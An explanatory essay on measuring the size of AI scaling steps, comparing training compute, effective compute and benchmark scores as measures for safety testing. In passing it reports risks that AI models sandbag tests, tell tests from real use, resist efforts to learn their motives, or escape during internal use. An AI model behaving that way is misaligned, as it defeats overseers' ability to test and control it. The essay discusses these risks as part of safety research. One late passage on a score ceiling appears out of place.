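# Measuring the Size of an AI Scaling Step by Inputs or by Outcomes

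## What a scaling step is and why its size matters

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually build each new version with more computation, better training methods, or both. Researchers call this growth scaling. A scaling step is the difference between a new model and the last model its developer fully tested. Some plans for developing AI safely depend on keeping each step small, so they need a way to measure it. A developer can measure a step by what goes into the new model, chiefly the computation used in training, or by how the finished model performs, such as how many questions it answers correctly on a standard exam. The two methods can give very different impressions of the same step.

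### Testing at each step

Under the safety plan, a developer trains a model slightly more capable than the last one, tests it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, fixes any problems, and only then trains the next model. If the safeguards rest on a mistaken assumption, the developer should discover the mistake in a model only slightly different from a familiar one, while that model can do only limited damage. After a large step, the developer may first discover the same mistake in a model that can do serious harm.

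This plan makes sense only if capability grows gradually. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, call this assumption "approximate continuity". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work.) They assume that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. A developer can then test its safety methods as it goes and prepare for the abilities that might plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, instead of for an AI of unlimited power. They consider a sudden gain tolerable if it does not take a model from complete inability to reliable performance, if such surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and if the gain stays within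 a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can accomplish.

Step size also matters for supervision. Shah and colleagues point out that supervising a system more capable than its overseer gets harder as the gap widens, and they expect developers to use AI models to help. In the debate *Will we get alignment by default*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that each generation of AI can help align the next (make its behavior match human intentions), all the way to superintelligence. If developers follow that plan, the size of each step is the capability gap between the new model and the older one helping to align it.

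Garriga-Alonso's opponent in the debate replies that humanity may get only one shot. Joe Carlsmith (2024) examines this worry in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. In its usual version, the critical try comes when an AI system first becomes powerful enough to take over the world if it chose to, because nobody could learn from a failure at that point. Carlsmith answers that people can still learn from smaller failures beforehand. The Moon landing worked the first time because engineers had practiced in settings that had lower stakes but were similar enough to be informative. This approach therefore depends on whether a weaker model is similar enough to the stronger one that follows it. Small steps should help but cannot guarantee this, since an AI might actively resist attempts to learn its motives while the stakes are low. Carlsmith also notes that developers may not know when the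 critical try is happening, which seems a good reason to test at every step and not just at a threshold set in advance.

### Level, step and rate

Discussions of AI growth often confuse three quantities, which are easiest to separate using computation because it has a standard unit. That unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model, and FLOP per second is the speed of a chip. Training totals are very large. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 of them, while ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days.

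Most of this arithmetic usually happens in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns patterns from a very large body of data. The next stage, post-training, includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones.

A level is a measurement of a single model. The European Union's AI Act uses a level when it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries special risks. A step is the change from the last model that went through full testing to the new one. A rate is change per unit of time. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold per year between 2010 and May 2024.

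Suppose a developer trains model A with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and tests it fully. It then trains model B with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, gives it only a few quick checks, and trains model C with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. All three models are above 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at that level doesn't distinguish them. Model C used twice the compute of model B, but the scaling step is fourfold because A is the last model the developer fully tested. If a year passed between A and C, the rate was fourfold per year; if three months passed, it was 256-fold per year (4 × 4 × 4 × 4).

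A fixed level also goes out of date, unlike a step. Inside Privacy's blog post *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes the report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, ten times the European figure.

Shah and colleagues' assumption is about steps and doesn't limit the rate of progress. They think it plausible that AI will automate much of AI research, in which case capability could grow very quickly in calendar time. But research effort, one of the inputs, would grow quickly too, so the gain per unit of input could stay gradual. Rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves people very little time to notice problems and respond, and a cap on step size does not remove that danger. A developer that needed one month for each full test could take twelve fourfold steps in a year and end with almost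 17 million times its starting compute without breaking a fourfold limit. In practice, it would run out of money and chips long before then.

### Measuring what goes in and what comes out

Measuring by inputs means judging the size of the step by the increase in what went into the model, such as the fourfold increase in training compute from A to C.

An output-based measure defines the size of the step by how the models perform on tests. The simplest kind uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method. If the benchmark has 500 questions, and model A answers 310 correctly while model C answers 355, the scores are 62% and 71%, and the step is nine percentage points. "Fourfold" and "nine points" both describe the step from A to C, but arithmetic alone cannot convert one into the other.

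According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run. Yet many techniques that developers apply afterwards improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, at far lower cost. Two models with the same compute estimate can therefore differ widely in capability.

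Test scores depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Testers can write better prompts, allow more computation for each answer, or add scaffolding, which is extra software such as a calculator or web browser. They can also try to get around the model's training to refuse. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, warned in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that a model may decline to help with a dangerous task it can do, and that a tester could mistake the refusal for inability.

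Elicitation can raise capability even without a new model. Shah and colleagues describe a case in which someone outside the company discovers a technique that greatly improves a model already in public use. Its users would then have abilities that no one had tested for safety, even though the training compute had not changed.

### What kind of scale a measure has

Scoring a model does not by itself measure anything. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, explain the difference with a mercury thermometer. The height of the mercury is a score, and people accept it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. People often lack a comparable understanding of benchmark scores.

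Temperature also illustrates three of the types of scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished in 1946. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Sorting days into cold, mild and hot shows that a hot day is warmer than a mild one, but not whether the gap between cold and mild is as big as the gap between mild and hot. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30. But zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water, so a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10. A ratio scale has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. The Kelvin scale starts at the lowest possible temperature, and on it the same two days are at about 283 and 293, a difference of roughly 3.5%.

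Training compute has a ratio scale because zero FLOP means no computation and 8 × 10^25 FLOP is four times 2 × 10^25. But four times the computation need not mean four times the capability. Developers generally count compute steps by multiplication, so going from 2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP is the same size of step as going from 2 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^26, even though the second adds ten times as many operations. Calling those steps equal is a convention, and it doesn't imply that they bring equal gains in capability.

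A ranking of models from best to worst is ordinal, so it shows that there was a step but not how big it was. Percentage scores are more informative in one narrow sense, because nine points on the 500-question benchmark is always 45 questions. But questions differ in difficulty, and the last 45 may be much harder for a model than the middle 45. A limit on step size means the same thing for weak and strong models only if capability is measured on something close to an interval scale, and researchers dispute whether capability has such a scale.

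### Four tests for a measure

A measure of step size can be good for one purpose and bad for another, and four tests help to show which.

One test of a measure is whether it tells the developer the size of the step before training. Compute does well on this test because the developer can estimate it from the training plan and check it afterwards. Before training, the developer can only forecast a benchmark score, and the forecast may be wrong.

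Another question is whether the measure tracks the capability that matters, which for a safety plan is the ability to cause the harm in question, such as by helping a novice build a weapon. Truong and Koyejo take up the psychologist Denny Borsboom's strict standard that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Compute can track dangerous capabilities very poorly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a specialized drug-discovery tool that normally avoids poisonous molecules. When its users reversed its goal to seek them out, it proposed tens of thousands of poisonous molecules in less than six hours. Specialized scientific models can need very little compute compared with large language models. Performance tests can also be poor measures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety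 Report 2026*, describe an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

A measure should also be hard to game. A developer may want its step to look small to stay under a limit, or large to help sell a product. It can raise a model's score by training on the benchmark's questions, or lower it by making little effort to elicit the model's abilities. Because a step is a difference, inflating the older model A's score also makes the step to model C look smaller. The model itself may distort the result by sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability on a test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Compute is more objective, although a developer still has some freedom in deciding which computation to count.

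Finally, the measure should be stable when developers change how they test the model. Suppose model A scored 62% without tools and model C scored 71% with a tool for running code. If A would have scored 69% with the same tool, seven of the nine points came from the tool and only two from the difference between the models. Training compute does not depend on which tools the testers supply.

A limit on step size applies to a model that does not exist yet, so it needs a measure that the developer knows before training. Test results would come too late for some of the risks. Anthropic's 2023 policy separated the dangers of using a model from the dangers of merely possessing one, which arise because a thief could steal the model or it could escape during internal use. The dangers of possession begin once the model exists, whether or not the company releases it.

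A safety judgement is different because the developer already has the model and must decide whether to release it or build on it. Knowing the size of the step in advance is therefore of little help. The developer needs a measure that tracks the dangerous capability, which may appear after model size only doubles or still be absent after it grows tenfold.

A plan that limits steps by compute but judges models by test results must allow for the mismatch between these measures. To do so, Anthropic's first policy required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer below the level of real concern. Shah and colleagues observe that the less predictable capability gains are, the wider these margins must be, until adequate protection becomes prohibitively expensive.

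## Effective compute as an input measure

A developer can build a better model without spending more FLOP on it, by finding a more efficient way to train. A count of raw FLOP misses that kind of gain. Effective compute, the unit of Anthropic's fourfold testing rule, includes it:

E = C × A

Effective compute is E = A × C, where C is training compute in FLOP and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. This gain is the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed result, relative to a reference method for which A is 1. If a new method reaches the reference method's result with a third of the FLOP, A is 3, and a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The reference method would have needed that much compute to produce an equally good model.

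*The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute. The old method gives a rising line. A better method shifts that line to the left, and A is the distance it shifts.

The size of a scaling step is then the ratio of the new model's effective compute to that of the last fully tested model, which equals the growth in C multiplied by the growth in A. Dividing the logarithm of this ratio by the logarithm of 4 gives the number of fourfold steps, so a 16-fold increase is two steps and an 8-fold increase is one and a half. The developer can get C from its training plan, so nearly all the difficulty is in estimating A.

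### Measuring the gain in efficiency

A developer can measure A for a new method by experiment. The developer first picks the result on which to compare the two methods. In pre-training this is usually the loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it was not trained on, so a lower loss is better.

The developer then trains a series of models with the old method, each with several times more compute than the last. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens, so at any given budget a bigger model means less text. The developer must find the best split between the two at every budget, because a poor split makes the method look worse than it is. The developer repeats the whole series with the new method, plots loss against compute for both,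 and compares how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 10^19 FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^18, A is 4. This horizontal gap between the curves is a ratio of compute, so it can multiply C. The vertical gap is a difference in loss, which has no obvious conversion into compute.

Patel and Han ran a recent public experiment of this kind for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of these at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Because loss depends on the text collection, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and moving from the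 2019 text to the 2025 text cut it by a factor of 12.0.

Multiplying those two figures would give a 44-fold gain, but when Patel and Han changed both together, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. When they removed improvements one at a time from a small model, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. A developer that multiplies the gains its engineers report for each trick will therefore overstate the step, so it has to compare the complete old and new methods.

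These experiments use far less compute than the full training run, so a developer can estimate A before committing to the full model. For example, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses a millionth of the compute of a run of 10^25 FLOP.

### Estimates from published models

Outsiders cannot run this experiment on methods that companies keep secret. Most estimates of A are instead based on how well published models perform, how much compute they took and when they appeared.

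Much of the later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which loss falls as parameters and training tokens increase, and assumed that better methods make each parameter and token count for a constant percentage more each year. The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. The published version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold per year. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the central estimate gives a 22,000-fold gain, though Ho and colleagues noted that nothing in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

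Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the formula treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. In fact, some have better methods than others, and a developer probably decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its methods work. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the gain from better methods to data, and its estimate of A is too low. If developers with better methods use less data because they need less, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true gain of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

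Whitfill suspects that the estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, loss responds to extra data with an exponent of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. On a first pass, that would mean they overstated the rate of progress ninefold, and an eight-month halving time would become six years. Ho and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill acknowledges that the two results could differ for many other reasons.

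Newer estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability index and found that the compute needed to reach a given index score fell about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated about threefold a year, with a range that Epoch AI lists as 2-fold to 40-fold.

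The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. For each capability level, the paper finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to the falling compute requirement. Such lines are often based on only a few models. In an extreme case given by Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be more than 200 million-fold.

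| Estimate | Design | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast (2026) | Controlled experiments up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1x | No interval for the rate |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Formula fitted to the loss of published models | 2.8x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model | 3x | 2x to 40x |
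| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Index of 38 benchmarks against compute | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Anson Ho's best guess, with post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI (2025) | Cheapest model at each capability level | 60x | Varies by capability level |

A developer that kept its training compute fixed for a year would still have taken a third of a fourfold step in effective compute by the lowest of these figures, and almost three such steps by the highest.

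Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known figures: the eight-month halving time, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and threefold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). These figures don't all independently confirm each other, because the last one concerns the cost of running finished models, after an adjustment for cheaper hardware, and a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

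### Gains that appear only at large scale

The two experimental estimates are the lowest in the table. Patel and Han think this is partly because their runs were too small to show gains that matter at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues tested that idea. They compared the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that the transformer displaced after 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, which requires larger models. Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gave a factor of about 77, and extending them to 2023 budgets, around 10^22 FLOP, gave a factor of 352 even for an early version of the transformer.

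This happens because the two curves have different slopes. The loss, minus the part that no model can remove, falls as a power of compute. If the old and new methods have the same exponent, the horizontal gap between their curves is constant and A is a single number. If the new method has a larger exponent, the gap widens. For example, when the old exponent is two-thirds of the new one, A grows as the cube root of the compute spent on the old method, so a thousandfold increase in that compute makes A ten times larger.

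Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tried gave a modest gain that stayed constant across compute budgets. They reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both of which give larger gains at larger budgets. The extrapolation is the weak point, because their largest transformer had only about 29 million parameters. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, described the team as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude.

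If the finding holds, a developer that measures A in small trials can badly underestimate a step. A developer that measured a 7.9-fold gain from the transformer in small trials in 2017 would have counted 1.5 fourfold steps, but the gain at full scale was about 77-fold, or 3.1 steps. Small trials can also overestimate a step. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale.

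The choice of reference method matters for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers, all built the same way, with training budgets that grow 4.1-fold a year. Measured against the LSTM, the efficiency of the series rises 63% a year, because the gap between the curves widens as the budgets grow. Measured against an ordinary transformer, it stays at twofold. Effective compute for the same models therefore grows 6.7-fold a year with the LSTM as the reference and 4.1-fold with the ordinary transformer. For a scaling step, the sensible reference is the method used for the last fully tested model, since the step is a comparison with that model rather than with the technology of 2012.

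C and A are therefore not independent. Whitfill and colleagues account for this in their forecasts by modeling how spending on compute leads to better algorithms. A developer that assumes A triples every year may be wrong in any year when its compute grows much faster or slower than usual.

### A worked example

Suppose the last fully tested model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer plans to spend 6 × 10^25 on the next one. Compute rises threefold, and small trials suggest that the new method is also three times as efficient, so effective compute rises 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Since log 9 / log 4 is about 1.6, the new model is 1.6 fourfold steps beyond the old one. Compute alone gives only 0.8 steps, so a developer that tests at every fourfold increase would test the new model if it measured effective compute, but not if it measured compute alone.

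If the efficiency gain could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 6-fold, the scaling step is between 4.5-fold and 18-fold, or 1.1 to 2.1 fourfold steps. The developer has therefore passed either one testing point or two, and if it has passed two, it should have stopped to build and test a model in between. A fourfold uncertainty in A always makes the count uncertain by one fourfold step, however precisely the developer knows C. With Epoch AI's interval of 2-fold to 50-fold for a year of progress, the same plan would be 1.3 to 3.6 steps.

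Uncertainty about the gain in A also makes it hard to plan a step of a given size. A developer that wants to take a single fourfold step may multiply its compute by 4 divided by the gain in A. If the gain is 1.5-fold, it may use 2.7 times its previous compute. If the gain is 6-fold, it must use a third less. Given the same trial results, a cautious developer would plan for the 6-fold gain, while a hurried one could defend assuming 1.5-fold.

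### Post-training and the compute-equivalent gain

The estimates so far mainly concern pre-training. For improvements made afterwards, researchers usually use the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) defined in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The researcher measures the performance of a model trained with compute C, applies the improvement, measures again, and estimates the training compute C′ at which the unimproved model would have matched the improved one. The gain is C′ divided by C.

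In one case, researchers trained a checking model to judge each step of a mathematical solution, whereas earlier checkers had learned only from the final answer. This raised the score by 8 percentage points. Using about 200 times the pre-training compute had raised it by 20 points. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8. The extra training added around 0.001% to the original compute, so C hardly changed.

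The same method applies to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1, an early reasoning model, on three benchmarks of science and mathematics. That is about 1.7 fourfold steps.

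E = C × A fits reasoning models badly because developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which uses FLOP of its own. When reinforcement learning was a small final step, a developer could ignore those FLOP and count the benefit in A. Once it takes a large share of training compute, its FLOP belong in C, but there is no reason to think that a FLOP of reinforcement learning improves a model as much as a FLOP of pre-training, and the right conversion rate probably differs from one skill to another. Epoch AI says there is too little public information about post-training compute to work out a reliable trend. The main estimate it knows of is an informal figure of threefold a year in Anthropic's policy, given without any reasoning.

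A compute-equivalent gain also depends on how much pre-training helps on the chosen test. Davidson and colleagues examined Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific and mathematical text. They estimated its gain at 1,700-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 5-fold on another, so the same training counts as 5.4 fourfold steps on the first and 1.2 on the second. They thought some of these figures were implausibly high. When extra pre-training barely raises a score, other improvements appear equivalent to a very large increase in compute. The gain has no meaningful value when no amount of pre-training would let a plain model do the task, for instance because the task requires running code.

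Better data causes a different problem. Ho and colleagues' 2024 formula could not separate better text from better use of the same text. An experiment can, but only with respect to a particular test. Patel and Han found that the Pile, which mixes web pages with medical papers, computer code, patents and court opinions, did much worse than an older and far smaller collection of web pages. Their benchmarks were multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and patents and court opinions probably helped little with those. A test of programming or legal knowledge might well have reversed the order. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have more room to absorb mediocre text, so a data gain measured in small trials may shrink at full scale.

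Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes A still harder to interpret. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and used 3% of the compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI adds that distillation does not let a developer go beyond the best model it already has. Judged by effective compute, a distilled model can therefore appear to be a large step when it is no more capable than a model the developer has already tested.

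The formula does not count computation used when a model is run. Davidson and colleagues describe AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for each problem and submits a few. A small version making a million attempts per problem beat a version that had about 100 times its training compute but made a thousand attempts. Anyone able to run the extra attempts would have gained the equivalent of more than three fourfold steps in training compute without further training. A trained model therefore has no single effective compute until the developer also specifies how much computation its users can apply to each answer.

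### How much of an input it is

Effective compute is only partly an input measure. A developer can count compute, C, without running any test, but it can find efficiency, A, only by looking at results, because a gain in efficiency means reaching the same result with less compute. The choice of result therefore affects the size of the step. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows that estimates of A for image recognition could vary about tenfold depending on the benchmark and target score that researchers chose. Better methods looked unimportant when the target was easy, because early models could reach it with a little more compute, but looked responsible for nearly all the progress when the target was hard.

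The dependence on results can become total, as the 2025 method of Ho and colleagues shows. They describe a model's index score S as

S = k ln C + b

where k is the amount that the score rises as compute grows and b stands for the quality of the training method. If the reference method has quality b₀, the efficiency gain is A = e^((b − b₀)/k). The only way to find b for a finished model is to subtract k ln C from its score. Putting that into E = C × A gives

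E = e^((S − b₀)/k)

and C has disappeared. Effective compute calculated in this way is the model's test score in another unit, and it would be the same if the developer had misreported its FLOP by a factor of ten.

The index gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a score of 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. With the average value of k, 0.168, the difference amounts to a 28-fold increase in effective compute, or 2.4 fourfold steps. Yet GPT-5 took less raw training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. The 28-fold estimate is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the highest and lowest family values, 0.20 and 0.12, give increases of 16-fold and 106-fold respectively.

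The circularity is much less serious when A comes from small trials. These are also tests, but they test other models, and the developer can finish them before the main run begins. Effective compute can therefore range from a pure input measure to a pure outcome measure, depending on where the developer got A.

| Measure | Known before the main run? | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Raw training FLOP | Yes | All gains from better methods, better data and more computing at the time of use |
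| Effective compute, with A from small trials | Yes, as an estimate | Gains that appear only at full scale, and most of post-training |
| Effective compute, with compute-equivalent gains for post-training | Only as a guess from earlier models | A single answer, since the gain can differ hundreds of times over between benchmarks |
| Effective compute worked back from the finished model's scores | No | Advance warning, and any independence from the choice of tests |
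| The test score itself | No | Advance warning, and a common unit with the compute budget |

Before training, a developer that wants to estimate effective compute, not just raw FLOP, can rely on little more than small trials and a generous allowance for post-training. After training, it can infer effective compute from the finished model's scores and compare the result with its estimate. If it planned a step of 1.6 and the scores imply 3, either the method gained more at full scale than in the trials or post-training added more than the allowance. Either way, the model is further from the last fully tested one than the developer intended, so the developer has reason to test it more thoroughly before using it to build the next model.

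At 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling was a score of 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The researchers fitted the ceiling to older models and checked whether newer ones stayed under it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many scored above it on the hard mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions. Post-training also improves these two skills the most, whereas models fresh from pre-training already come close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge.

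Making the ceiling depend on compute, instead of using one fixed score for every model, only reduced the average error in the share of newer models under the ceiling from 3.6% to 2.2%. Zhang and colleagues made the comparison over just the range of compute that the older and newer models shared, so they found that a ceiling can last from one generation to the next at the same compute. A developer about to train its largest model so far needs a ceiling that holds beyond that range.

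### The dispute over sudden abilities

An error of a few points in a forecast is tolerable, but a new ability that appears without warning is much worse. Researchers call these emergent abilities, and Ganguli and colleagues gave the best-known early examples. Versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of correct programs hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled.

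## How well inputs predict capability before training

A developer that limits the size of its scaling steps has to apply the limit before the new model exists, when it has no test results to go on. This is the main argument for limiting inputs, and it has three premises:

- The developer must set the limit before the training run, because some dangers begin as soon as the model exists.
- Before the run, the developer knows only the inputs.
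- The inputs set a ceiling on how capable the model can be.

If all three premises hold, the limit should apply to the inputs. The premise about timing is mostly sound, although a developer can also stop a run partway through. The premise about knowledge is consistent with forecasting test scores, because a developer has to calculate the forecast from the inputs. The forecast is therefore only as good as the relationship between inputs and capability, so most of the argument depends on whether inputs set a ceiling.

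Putting an upper bound on a model's ability takes less information than predicting it exactly. If quadrupling compute never raised ability by more than a known amount, a developer could rely on a fourfold limit on compute without knowing exactly how good the next model would be.

### The case for compute and the case against

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the advantages of using a fixed level of compute to decide which models regulators supervise, and most of them also apply to scaling steps. A developer can calculate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data, and has good reason to be accurate because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions. A cloud company can check the amount of compute without seeing the model's design. A developer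 that cuts compute to get under a limit without changing its methods ends up with a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler gave several measures a rough first ranking, including these three:

| | Training compute | Capability tests | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Low to medium | Medium |
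| Measurable before development | Yes | No | No |
| Outsiders' ability to verify it | High | Medium | Medium |

The "No" for effective compute is a little harsh, since small trials give an estimate before the main run. Still, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.9 and the errors at each stage were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.73. Heim and Koessler would use compute only to pick out the models that need a closer look, and capability tests to decide on most safety measures.

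*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that even this gives compute too much weight. Hooker writes that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold only for pre-training loss, and that these laws have predicted particular abilities poorly. Small models have also improved quickly. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. Parameters are not the same as compute, since a developer can train a small model on far more text, but Hooker attributes much of the change to better data and methods.

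These comparisons are mostly between models from different developers and years, so they are stronger evidence against a fixed legal threshold than against a step limit, which compares a developer's new model with its own last one. Hooker similarly distinguishes choosing the amount of data for the next large run from extrapolating a trend across several orders of magnitude, which is much harder. A developer therefore needs to know how far ahead it can predict from its inputs, which differs for loss, benchmark scores and dangerous abilities.

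### From compute to loss

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explained in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that if a developer increases model size, data and training compute in the right proportions, loss falls along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Deviations from the line are tiny over several orders of magnitude. This is a power law, so each fourfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same percentage.

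In a more recent test, *Information Capacity* (2025) used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to predict the loss of a model from the same series with 72 billion, 144 times as many, with an error of 0.50%. Loss predictions from smaller models to larger ones were generally too high, so the larger models did slightly better than forecast. A safety limit based on such predictions could therefore allow a model that is more capable than intended.

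The models in a series share a design and a training method. When a developer changes its method, the scaling curve shifts by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which developers can badly misjudge from small trials. Hooker adds that researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models because each one is expensive to train. Still, if the next step uses the same method, the loss forecast is among the most reliable in this field.

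### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss is an average over a huge range of text, and a benchmark covers a tiny part of it. Ganguli and colleagues compare loss to seasonal averages and benchmark scores to daily weather.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined which steps in calculating multiple-choice scores make them harder to predict from compute, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. They began with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a science benchmark, this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they calculated the correct answer's probability relative to the other answers on offer, that share fell to 40%. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened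 the relationship further. A larger model may give more probability to both the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so a forecast has to predict both.

Predictions do work over short distances. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied Pythia, a public family of small models, on school mathematics problems. They fitted the formula

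−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

where C is pre-training compute, E₀ is the part of the failure that more compute cannot remove, and C₀ and α set how fast the rest shrinks. They fitted it to the cheaper models and predicted the most expensive one. The forecast was reliable when the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target in compute, or 1.5 orders when each model made 10,000 attempts per problem. A fourfold step is only 0.6 of an order of magnitude, well inside that range. But the target model took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP uses more than 4,000 times as much.

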